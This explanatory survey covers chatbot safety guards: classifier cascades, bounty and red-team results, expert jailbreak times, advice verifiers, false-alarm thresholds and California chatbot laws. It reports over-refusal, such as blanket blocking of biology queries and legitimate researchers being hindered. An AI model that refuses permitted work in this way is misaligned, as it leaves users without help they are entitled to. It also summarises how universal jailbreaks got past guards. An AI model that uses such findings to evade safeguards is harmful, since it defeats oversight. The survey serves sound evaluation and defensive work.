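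A clean bounty result can prove little. No participant found an attack that got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions, but according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final system's clean record comes from the same kind of program, with about a third as many queries.

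The claimed drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% fall, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% was the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured when they ran the 2025 chemical-weapons classifiers on 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues' version of the old pair refused 0.073% of live traffic. Against that figure, the fall would be about a third. The final system also refused more than the two designs just before it. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The saving in computation is much clearer, because the final system uses less than a twentieth as much as the old pair.

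### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI uses a similar design for a model it released in September 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In all conversations, a fast classifier checks whether messages concern biological and chemical dangers or cybersecurity. It passes relevant messages to a larger reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, which decides where a reply falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks high-risk replies.

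Cunningham and colleagues note that a topic filter of this kind flags a subject, while Anthropic's lightweight check is meant to detect attacks. A topic filter will escalate a biology student's homework as well as a request for a weapon, which gives the larger model more to check. But an attacker has to hide the subject itself to avoid escalation.

OpenAI also uses classifiers on the model's own activations in higher-risk uses. When a classifier detects signs that harmful text may be coming, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen while another check runs. The reply then either resumes or stops permanently. Users wait only when a reply is flagged, whereas a fixed buffer delays every reply. As with Anthropic's probe, this helps only if the activation classifier flags the reply in time.

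The company trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers so that they are less likely to make the same mistakes. Some requests may still be hard for every layer, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with their seven safeguards.

OpenAI reports that, with no classifiers in place, GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of attacks seeking severe biological harm, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 10.3%. On cybersecurity attacks, the rates were 91.5% and 59.0%. OpenAI had other models write these attacks to defeat its earlier models, so the older model was expected to score low.

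An outside test of the safeguarded system gave a less impressive result. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, sent requests that it thought the chatbot should refuse, along with harmless ones:

| Chatbot with safeguards | Requests it should have refused but did not | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.8% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17.1% | 4.7% |

The newer system missed half as many harmful requests but refused nearly five times as many harmless ones. SecureBio counted a reply as a refusal if it didn't substantively answer the question, even when nothing blocked it. SecureBio noted in its earlier assessment that the other replies varied in risk, so 17.1% is not the share that would have helped someone make a weapon. SecureBio and OpenAI may also disagree about which requests a chatbot should refuse.

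Four private red-teaming organizations also attacked the safeguards and were told which layer had blocked them. None found an attack that met OpenAI's criteria, which require an attack to get around the policy while leaving the model able to do the task well. OpenAI's own automated searches found new attacks that got the model to help exploit software flaws, and the company says it added protections against them. These searches had access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal policies, which an ordinary attacker could not see.

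In *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate tasks, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### How long it takes experts to get through

Companies measure their own guards in different ways, so the most comparable outside evidence is the time an expert needs to defeat them. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers models released up to October 2025. The institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. An expert needed ten minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one system, using a publicly known weakness. For another system, released six months later, an expert needed more than seven hours and had to develop a new attack.

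The difference is about fortyfold, but it comes from only two systems. The institute found that basic, widely available attacks still worked on other recent systems. It attributes the variation mainly to how much effort a company puts into its defenses. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack among models in a public red-teaming competition.

The institute expects a novice to take far longer than seven hours, and its testers sometimes have unusual help. When they examined the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI gave them access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, its internal policies and the reasoning of its monitoring models. Publishing a jailbreak can cut the time to minutes, though, as the ten-minute case shows. Automation may reduce it too. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal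 jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Protection is also much weaker outside the subjects that companies guard most closely. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute described a model whose safeguards took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. A company may train an extra classifier for only one kind of danger, and some categories are harder to guard because harmful requests resemble many legitimate ones. Even within a single category, the institute found malicious requests that chatbots answered without any attack.

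## Verifiers that check whether advice is correct

A chatbot can give dangerous advice on a permitted subject. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol to take for a mild headache, and the chatbot recommends 2,000 mg at once, twice the usual maximum single dose for an adult. A response classifier may not flag the reply, because the question is innocent and many policies have no category for wrong advice. Even if the policy covers wrong doses, the classifier can't recognize the error unless its underlying language model has learned the correct dose.

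The 2,000 mg dose is an example from *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied a similar blind spot in medical benchmarks. The researchers took a chatbot's answers to health questions, had a second model insert one error into each, and scored both versions against the benchmark's own checklists. The most common result was a tie, and in one example a hundredfold dose error did not change the score. Clinicians largely agreed that dose errors could change a patient's treatment, but these were among the errors the checklists detected worst. Like a guard's list of forbidden categories, a checklist catches only what its writers anticipated.

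Guards that treat medicine as a sensitive subject don't solve this problem. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6% of 1,100 harmful medical requests and 7.4% of 1,000 harmless clinical questions. The guard was tested only on requests, so the result doesn't show whether it would detect a wrong dose in a reply.

An output verifier compares the reply with a document, a table of permitted values, a set of rules or other answers to the same question.

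### Matching each claim to a source

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tested a verifier that checks answers against European heart guidelines. It works in five steps:

1. The chatbot writes an answer of six or seven sentences without seeing the guidelines.
2. A cheaper language model splits the answer into single claims and sets aside those about the individual patient, which a general guideline can't confirm.
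3. A search program finds the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each remaining claim.
4. The cheaper model reads the passages and labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable.
5. The chatbot rewrites the refuted claims, and the new answer goes through the same checks, up to three times.

For the headache question, the verifier would check the claim that an adult can take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once. The search should find a dosing guide, and the model should label the claim as refuted. This works only if a document covers the question, the search finds the right passage, and the model interprets it correctly.

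A verifier that can't see the source passages may block good replies or release bad ones, depending on how the system treats uncertainty. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a set of guards for small language models. On 200 questions, the final check made the right decision 96.0% of the time when it could see the passages the chatbot had used. Without them, its accuracy fell to 69.5% and the share of replies it blocked rose from 5.5% to 34.0%. The replies it released were about as faithful to the passages as before, so withholding the passages mainly led the check to block good answers.

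*DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a verifier for diabetes reports that lets a claim pass when its language model is uncertain. The verifier caught 16 of 20 unsupported claims and flagged none of the 20 supported ones. Three of the four misses occurred because the model was uncertain. In the fourth, a number in the unsupported claim also appeared in the source passage, which led the model to accept the claim.

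SAFESHIELD's best-known result for source checking is a faithfulness rate of 89.5%, against 82.0% for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding guards to a chatbot. The rate is the share of answers that agree with the retrieved passages, and the difference is 30 answers out of 400. Because the rate covers the answers each complete system produced, it doesn't show what share of unfaithful answers the verifier caught. The questions came from a general reading-comprehension test, and both systems found the right passage every time. Real advice is harder to check, because the right passage may not exist and an answer can be faithful to a passage that is out of date.

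A verifier can search the web instead of a fixed collection. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of answers that the checklists had scored equally, each pair containing an original answer and a version with an inserted error. The system picked out the error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, so a guard that blocked every flagged answer would have blocked more than half of the originals. Nobody checked whether those flags were correct.

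### An audit of 606 flags

Many studies of verifiers treat each flag as a real error. Masimov and colleagues instead checked every claim their verifier refuted on its first pass. They had run 160 questions three times each under four search settings, which produced 606 flags:

| What the audit found | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim contradicted the guideline | 284 | 47% |
| The claim agreed with the guideline, and the verifier was wrong | 235 | 39% |
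| The claim was correct according to another source, and the guideline did not contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim followed a different edition of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Precision was therefore just under half. It peaked at 50.6% when the search covered only the guideline and section relevant to the question. In practice, a system would first have to identify that section.

To estimate the misses, a physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verifier's verdicts and judged five of them wrong. The sample deliberately included extra claims that a second model had disputed. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 of 14,274. Comparing this with the 284 errors the verifier caught gives a rough recall:

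*284 ÷ (284 + 452) ≈ 39%*

The sample is small, and the researchers' range of 95 to 963 wrong claims would put recall between 23% and 75%. However, their own measure gives a similar result. Of the 59 distinct errors they confirmed, a single run caught 36% to 41%, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Each run appears to have started from a new answer, so some apparent misses may be runs in which the chatbot didn't make that error.

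The paper reports that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error. That figure counts only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end, so it leaves out wrong claims that the verifier had accepted. If the estimate of 452 such claims is right, there was about one for every four answers. The five that the physician found were small deviations, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and none was invented. These can still matter when a treatment decision depends on a threshold.

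Rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the audit counted in final answers. When the verifier wrongly refutes a correct claim, the chatbot may replace it with an incorrect one.

### Comparing numbers with an approved table

A program can check doses using arithmetic in place of some of the language model's judgment. It finds the substance, number and unit in the reply, looks up the permitted range, converts the units and checks whether the dose falls within that range. If the limit is 1,000 mg per dose, the program would flag a recommendation of 2,000 mg regardless of how confident the reply sounded.

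To check a dose, a program needs a table of maximum doses for each substance, use and kind of person taking it. It also has to read the reply correctly. If the reply gives the dose as "2 g" and the program ignores the unit, it will compare 2 with a limit of 1,000 mg and find nothing wrong. A reply that recommends 1,000 mg every two hours would pass a check on single doses even though it adds up to 12,000 mg in a day.

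*KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives farming advice in Bengali and checks the doses it recommends. If a farmer asks which pesticide to use without naming a crop, the system asks for the crop first. It then searches about 2,100 passages from Bangladeshi agricultural authorities, and a language model drafts an answer from the results. A verifier deletes any sentence that gives a dose if the retrieved passages don't support the dose or if the number falls outside the range that the national research institutes permit. In the demonstration, the draft recommends ten times the permitted dose for potato blight, so the verifier removes that sentence and the farmer receives the rest.

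In a test on 38 answers with 118 dosage errors inserted, the verifier removed 114 of the errors (96.6%). It rejected none of the 38 original answers.

That is a good result on a narrow test. The researchers chose the errors, and a language model's own mistakes may look different. They inserted about three errors per answer, so the 118 cases aren't independent. A verifier that rejected 7.5% of correct answers would still have about a 5% chance of accepting all 38 correct answers. The researchers also describe the 38 answers as previously verified. If those answers had already passed the same check, we would expect them to pass again.

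The test also covers only dosage claims. If a reply names the wrong plant disease but gives the correct dose for treating that disease, there is no dosage error to find.

A larger test, with 350 errors inserted into cases built from official passages, gives a better picture of the verifier's weaknesses:

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Dose too high | 100% (76 of 76) |
| Dose too low | 100% (67 of 67) |
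| Wrong chemical | 85% |
| Wrong unit | 73% |
| Invented waiting time before harvest | 65% |
| All errors | 84.6% (296 of 350) |

The verifier is excellent at catching a dose that is too high or too low when that is the only mistake, but it caught only 153 of the 207 other errors (74%). Those errors can be just as serious, since a wrong unit can change a dose a thousandfold and the waiting time before harvest protects people who eat the crop.

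The verifier also depends on the search finding passages about the right crop. In a separate test, an unrestricted search returned at least one passage about another crop for 36.5% of 400 difficult questions. A dose meant for chili could then seem to support the same number in advice about potatoes. Restricting the search to the farmer's crop and filtering the results reduced that rate to zero, but the researchers measured it with the same list of crop names that the filter uses. They also inspected 30 sets of results by hand and found that four included crops missing from the list.

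### Applying fixed rules

Some advice is wrong only for certain people. Farrow and colleagues give the example of recommending isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to someone who is pregnant. A verifier can handle this with a fixed rule that blocks any recommendation of isotretinoin to pregnant users. A program applies this rule consistently, but it needs the user's pregnancy status, which she may not have mentioned.

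In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based verifier for mental-health chatbots. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four rules. Replies must include a crisis resource when the user is in crisis, refer the user to a professional when distress is moderate or worse, never give a dose for a medication they name, and never encourage self-harm or disordered eating. The verifier needs no table of doses because the dose rule forbids all doses, correct or not.

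A language model answers fifteen factual questions about the conversation and the reply, such as whether the user mentions a means of suicide. A text search establishes a sixteenth fact, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, the US crisis and emergency numbers. A program then applies the rules to these sixteen facts. The researchers checked the rules on all 393,216 valid combinations of facts. This can show that the rules are consistent, but not that the language model answered the questions correctly.

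They compared this system with the same language model judging replies directly against the written rules. On 294 conversations, the two methods reached the same final outcome only 35.4% of the time, although they agreed on the dose rule in 95.2% of cases. The direct judge wrongly flagged 55 of the 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911 as missing a crisis resource, a mistake the rule-based system can't make. But the rule-based system raised more false alarms about crisis resources overall, flagging 39 of the 81 cases that clinicians had labeled as having no violation, while the direct judge flagged 23. Each method missed two of 13 violations.

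Most of the excess caution came from facts the language model couldn't determine, because the system then defaults to the more dangerous answer. On 500 health questions chosen to test overcaution, the system blocked 16.0% of replies, added a referral to 72.8% and left 11.2% unchanged. Lyu and colleagues conclude that it isn't ready for users. An earlier version had blocked 6.0% of the same replies. Rewording the questions put to the language model caused most of the increase, and revising the rules had less effect.

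Campellone, Flom and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, tested simpler rules in a small two-week trial of an experimental version of the Woebot mental-health chatbot in 2023. This version used a language model and was not available to the public. Its instructions told it not to diagnose or give medical advice, and a program checked its replies for banned words and incorrect formatting. The company's team reviewed all 2,207 replies generated for the 81 people assigned to this version and found no broken rules. For similar users, this result would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above about 0.14%.

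However, the trial excluded people who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a suicide plan. Following the rules also didn't guarantee a good reply. When one user said only that they felt hungover, the chatbot answered that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories." The reviewers disliked the reply, but it passed because it broke none of the rules.

"Verification" can also mean a check on the user instead of the advice. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a second model rereads messages that a classifier has flagged, to decide whether the user is really at risk. The system identified 92% of unsafe conversations, but that figure doesn't measure whether the chatbot's advice was correct.

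### Asking the same question several times

A consistency check generates several answers to the same question and compares their meaning, without needing documents or rules. If the chatbot recommends 500 mg of paracetamol in one answer, 1,000 mg in another and 2,000 mg in a third, it is probably guessing, and the system flags the reply. Each additional answer takes more computation, and the check misses errors that the chatbot repeats, such as recommending 2,000 mg every time.

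Zhou and colleagues tested SAFESHIELD's consistency check on 400 replies, 64 of them wrong. If one wrong and one correct reply were picked at random, the check would rate the wrong one as more suspicious 72.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The check's F1 was 0.427, or 42.7 on the scale used for the guards above. A check that caught 39 of the 64 wrong replies and flagged 80 of the 336 correct ones would score about the same. Flagging every reply would score 27.6. The check did better than the six alternatives the researchers tried, including asking a language model once whether the reply was right, which scored 34.8. But a company that relied on this check alone to block replies would probably block more correct replies than wrong ones.

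Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how repeated errors affect a standard consistency check. They generated 15 extra answers to each trivia or science question and separated the errors that the model repeated every time from those that varied. The check scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same ranking measure for errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 for repeated errors, roughly what guessing would achieve.

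Larger models made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. If that trend continues, consistency checks will catch a shrinking share of mistakes as chatbots improve.

Using a second, different model helps catch repeated errors. When one model made the same error every time, a model from another developer consistently made that error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues improved the detection of repeated errors by training a detector on the internal states of both models. They tested models with at most 72 billion parameters. Newer models may share more mistakes, given the earlier finding that models' errors become more correlated as they grow more capable.

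### Tests against people seeking bad advice

None of these studies measured how well an advice verifier works when someone deliberately tries to elicit a wrong answer. KrishokTech's researchers switched off the dosage verifier when they tested the system with harmful requests. SAFESHIELD's researchers tested such requests with and without the output check, but they counted harmful content, not incorrect advice. The other evaluations used ordinary or borderline questions, simulated conversations or planted errors.

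Verifiers could miss more errors than the published rates indicate when a user is trying to get past them. In KrishokTech's larger test, the verifier missed 15% of all errors but 35% of invented waiting times, its weakest category. If a user could steer the chatbot toward that category, the miss rate would be closer to 35%. A user can also lie about the facts that a rule depends on, for example by denying a pregnancy.

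A program that compares a dose with a fixed table should be harder to manipulate than a language model that reads the whole reply. A convincing justification for the wrong dose could lead the model to approve it, but can't change the program's result if the dose is extracted correctly. This is a reason to use numerical checks where a table exists, though the difference still needs testing.

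## Thresholds, false alarms and what follows a flag

Every guard gives some safe replies higher scores than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates the two. With a higher threshold, a guard interrupts fewer safe replies but misses more harmful ones. The best setting depends on how rare harmful replies are and on what the company does after a flag.

### A million replies

On its six benchmarks, HaloGuard 2.0 misses 19.5% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 14.3% of safe ones. Suppose it had the same error rates on a million replies from a live chatbot, 1,000 of them harmful:

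- Harmful replies caught: 1,000 × 0.805 = 805
- Safe replies flagged: 999,000 × 0.143 ≈ 142,900
- Share of flags that are right: 805 ÷ (805 + 142,900) ≈ 0.6%

On the benchmarks, 84.1% of the guard's flags were right, because nearly half of the replies are harmful. In the imagined traffic there are 999 safe replies for every harmful one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than catches. A real test of the multilingual HaloGuard shows a milder version of this effect. Its false-alarm rate (6.1%) is lower than its miss rate (7.5%), but Lenin and colleagues counted 1,482 false alarms and 360 misses, because only one reply in six is harmful.

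The rate of one harmful reply in 1,000 is an assumption. If the rate were 7%, about 30% of the flags would be right. Roughly 7% of the requests in ToxicChat, the collection of real messages that Artificial Analysis used, are toxic, but the share of harmful replies is probably lower because models answer most harmful requests safely. At one in 1,000, the guard could wrongly flag no more than 805 of the 999,000 safe replies, or 0.08%, for at least half its flags to be right.

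Raising the threshold far enough to reach that rate would make the guard miss many more harmful replies. The table below estimates how many, assuming that the guard's scores for safe and harmful replies follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match HaloGuard's measured error rates. The first row uses the measured rates, and the others follow from the assumption.

| False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies flagged | Flags that are right |
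|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.3% | 19.5% | 805 | 142,900 | 0.6% |
| 5% | 39% | 610 | 50,000 | 1.2% |
| 1% | 66% | 340 | 10,000 | 3.3% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 120 | 1,000 | 11% |

Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, especially at the extremes, but the pattern is hard to avoid. In the last row, the guard misses most harmful replies, and nearly nine in ten of its flags are still wrong.

Moving a threshold only trades false alarms against misses, but better training can reduce both. HaloGuard's corrective training lowered its false-alarm rate from 23.0% to 14.3% and its miss rate from 30.2% to 19.5%.

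### Putting a price on each error

If a guard's score were the true probability *p* that a reply is harmful, the best threshold would follow from two costs. Let *F* be the cost of flagging a safe reply and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging is worthwhile when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

*p × M > (1 − p) × F, which means p > F ÷ (F + M)*

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the company should flag any reply with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. If it then responds to flags more gently, so that a false alarm is only a tenth as bad as before, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Treating wrongly flagged users better therefore lets the company use a lower threshold and catch more harmful replies.

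Few scores are true probabilities. About a third of the replies in HaloGuard's English training data are harmful, so its scores probably overstate the risk in ordinary traffic. A company would need to set the threshold using a labeled sample of its own conversations. It also can't choose a separate threshold for each kind of conversation, because it can't tell in advance which kind the guard will get. Lenin and colleagues used a single rule for that reason, although they found that choosing a separate threshold for each benchmark would have raised their average F1 by about three points.

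How much a false alarm or a missed harmful reply matters depends on the product. Artificial Analysis recommends that consumer chatbots and creative tools favor letting safe content through, and that clinical tools and child-safety products favor catching harm.

### Why benchmarks exaggerate false alarms

The 14.3% rate would be too high for a real product, because someone who sent 20 messages a day would lose nearly three good answers daily. Anthropic's latest weapons classifiers flagged 0.05% of queries in live traffic. At that rate, the same person would have a query flagged about once every 100 days. An earlier version of the classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

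A guard's false-alarm rate should be much lower in ordinary use than on a benchmark, because benchmark designers choose safe examples that are easily mistaken for harmful ones, such as the alarming-sounding requests in XSTest. Ordinary users also ask for recipes and help with spreadsheets, which a guard is unlikely to flag.

Suppose that 1% of safe replies in live traffic are as difficult as those in the benchmarks, and that the guard flags 14.3% of these and 0.05% of the rest. Its overall false-alarm rate would be 0.19%. In the million replies, it would raise about 1,900 false alarms instead of 142,900, and about 30% of its flags would be right if it still caught 805 harmful replies. The 1% and 0.05% are invented to illustrate how a guard with poor benchmark results could still be usable. In this example, the difficult 1% of safe replies would account for about three-quarters of the false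 alarms.

Many false alarms come from replies that discuss a sensitive topic for a legitimate reason. For example, an explanation of how a type of software flaw works can help an engineer fix one, but it uses most of the same words as instructions for an attack. Other false alarms come from harmless uses of alarming words. Lenin and colleagues found that their guard reacted to "coke" as a drink, "shoot" in photography and "kill the lights".

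Training on harmless examples of both kinds helped on some tests. HaloGuard's false-alarm rate fell from 14.1% to 5.4% on XSTest-Response, but only from 27.7% to 27.0% on Aegis 2.0. The small change on Aegis 2.0 may be because NVIDIA's policy permits some replies that HaloGuard's forbids, a difference that more examples won't resolve.

A guard can also flag a safe reply because the request sounded dangerous, as the first HaloGuard did. Guards that check only the request can't avoid this. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) tested several such guards on a model that handles both images and text, and found that they substantially increased refusals of harmless requests.

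Relabeling borderline replies as safe can reduce false alarms, but, like raising the threshold, it can also let more harmful replies through. When HaloGuard's developers tried it on 19,033 replies, false alarms halved but recall fell by 17 points. If the released guard changed by the same amounts, it would interrupt about 71,000 fewer safe replies in the million and let through 170 more harmful ones. That is about 420 fewer interruptions for each extra miss, which might be worthwhile if the missed replies are rude jokes but not if they involve weapons.

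### Biologists and broad classifiers

False alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work is close to a forbidden subject. During a hantavirus outbreak, Anthropic's restrictions on its Claude chatbot reportedly hindered researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about a pathogen. Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots into coughing up bioweapon recipes* and Constantin's (2026) *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* both relay the case from a Wall Street Journal investigation. Digital Trends doesn't identify the Claude model or explain whether a guard or the model's own training caused the refusals, so the case shows who can be affected but not how often. Digital Trends also reports that OpenAI's executives have been reluctant to make ChatGPT refuse large numbers of biology questions because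 public-health workers and drug researchers depend on it.

Anthropic accepted many false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and a more precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer. The classifier had a wide "safety margin", a band of content that it blocked even though it was very likely harmless.

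In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained it. Biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in the company's tests. If the newly allowed queries should have been allowed, roughly 85% of the earlier blocks were false alarms. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content, but the announcement gives no miss rate for either version. The HaloGuard experiment shows that recall can fall unnoticed when false alarms drop sharply.

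### Seven ways to respond to a flag

The simplest response to a flag is to stop the reply, but if the flag is a false alarm, the user loses a harmless reply. The other responses change how much harm results from either a false alarm or a missed harmful reply.

| Response | What a false alarm costs the user | Error it makes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the reply | The whole answer, or the rest of it | Neither |
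| Replace it with a safer answer | Some detail and some waiting | False alarms |
| Reroute to a weaker model | Some quality | False alarms |
| Show crisis resources | A moment's distraction | False alarms |
| Send to human review | Privacy, and a delay if the reply waits | False alarms, if the reviewer can reverse the flag |
| Alert a parent | Privacy and perhaps trust | Misses, because an adult can step in |
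| Suspend the account | All use of the product | Misses, because one catch prevents later attempts |

**Rerouting.** At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic reported that this happened in less than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% of queries above, because one session can contain many queries and Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects.

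*Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives some idea of how much rerouting lowers performance. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The overall rate was 22.0%, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks. If they had blocked those tasks outright, the overall rate would have been about 19%. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest, so the gap in pass rates doesn't exactly measure the effect of rerouting.

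Rerouting makes sense when the danger depends on the model's ability, as it does with weapons research. It offers little protection against a reply that encourages self-harm, because a weaker model can write one just as easily.

A company also has to decide whether users should know about a flag. Anthropic at first hid the safeguards that limited Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the company's reasoning that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and raise very few false alarms. After users objected, Anthropic made the safeguards visible. It told Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong tradeoff, and warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. A user who doesn't know about a flag can't rephrase the question, challenge the decision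 or discount a worse answer.

Visible blocks also let attackers learn by trial and error. To discourage this, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before any reply appears. According to its support page, these include requests blocked by the biology classifier. The company charges in the categories where it says false alarms are rarest, but users whose harmless requests are wrongly blocked in those categories still pay.

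Human reviewers can consider context that a classifier misses, but only if there are few enough flags to review. At two minutes each, reviewing the 143,700 flags in the first million-reply example would take about 4,800 hours. With the lower false-alarm rate of 0.19%, it would take about 90 hours. Review also comes too late to protect the user unless the company holds the reply back. An analysis from the California State Assembly describes a proposal under which the chatbot would pause the conversation after a credible sign of a crisis, and a human moderator would decide what to do next.

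Suspending flagged accounts can make up for a weak guard, because repeat attackers are likely to be flagged eventually. If a guard catches 20% of attacks and each attempt is independent, it has an 89% chance of flagging at least one of ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But false alarms accumulate in the same way. If the guard wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless messages, someone who sends 2,000 of them has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, so a company that suspended accounts after a single flag would lose many legitimate customers. Both calculations assume that flags are independent, which they aren't. An attacker who disguises requests well may get through every time, and a toxicologist may set off the guard repeatedly.

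Companies therefore have reason to look for other evidence before suspending anyone. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes five cases in which users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. Anthropic cut off accounts even though it didn't know whether the researchers were trying to make a weapon (Tom's Guide, *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*). Evading the restrictions broke Anthropic's rules whatever the users' purpose, so the decision was easier to defend than one based only on the subject of their research.

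### What California requires when a user mentions suicide

Some companies must by law show crisis resources. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give humanlike replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. It excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and some voice assistants. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

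Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the company maintains a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line. The company must also publish details of the protocol on its website. The law doesn't require the company to end the conversation, involve a human reviewer or contact anyone else.

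The law calls for detection in both what the user writes and what the chatbot writes, but it sets no maximum miss rate for either. The closest it comes to an accuracy standard is requiring "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis notices they sent. That count doesn't measure how many users in crisis the checks missed, because a company that sent 10,000 notices might have missed 100 other users or 10,000.

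A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law doesn't penalize unnecessary notices, so companies have good reason to set a low threshold. That is probably the right incentive, since an unneeded hotline number barely inconveniences the user, although people may start to ignore a notice that appears too often.

A second law, SB 1119, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2026, keeps this duty and adds stronger ones for users under 18. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). His parents' lawsuit alleges that the chatbot gave him information about suicide methods.

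From July 2027, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm by a child must take at least one of two steps, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). The first is to alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's and tell the child about the alert, unless alerting the parent would risk serious harm to the child. The second is to give the child a quick way to connect directly to a crisis line. A company can meet the duty with the crisis line alone, although a California State Senate press release describes the bill as requiring notice to a parent when there is a credible threat. Once the company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable.

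Adam's Law in effect sets two thresholds. The chatbot must offer a referral whenever a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but the company has to consider alerting a parent only when the danger is credible and imminent. The higher threshold for alerts makes sense because a mistaken alert can reveal something a child had told no one. The exception for alerts that would endanger the child is harder to apply, since a guard's score for suicide risk doesn't show whether the parent is the cause.

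Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Companies that choose parental alerts will have to make sure the alerts work, since some have failed in tests of live chatbots.

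## How many attacks open guard models catch

People who want a harmful answer often disguise their requests, so a guard's error rates on ordinary conversations are a poor measure of how well it stops them. Researchers test this by giving a guard a collection of known attacks and counting how many it flags. In every study in this section, the researchers tested their own system, usually alongside rival guards, so patterns that recur across the studies are more trustworthy than any one ranking.

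### One test set, two tasks

On WildGuardTest, HaloGuard's input guard has an F1 of 95.9 on requests, and its output guard has an F1 of 71.9 on replies. Lenin and colleagues report that the output guard missed about 85 of the 282 harmful replies and wrongly flagged about 69 of the 1,407 safe ones.

Part of this 24-point gap arises because harmful replies are rarer than harmful requests, which lowers the output guard's precision and therefore its F1. *Reflect-Guard* (Lin, You and colleagues, 2026) counts 754 harmful requests among the 1,699 in the set, or 44%, while only 17% of the replies are harmful. If 44% of the replies had been harmful and the output guard had kept the same error rates, its F1 would have been about 79, closing roughly a third of the gap.

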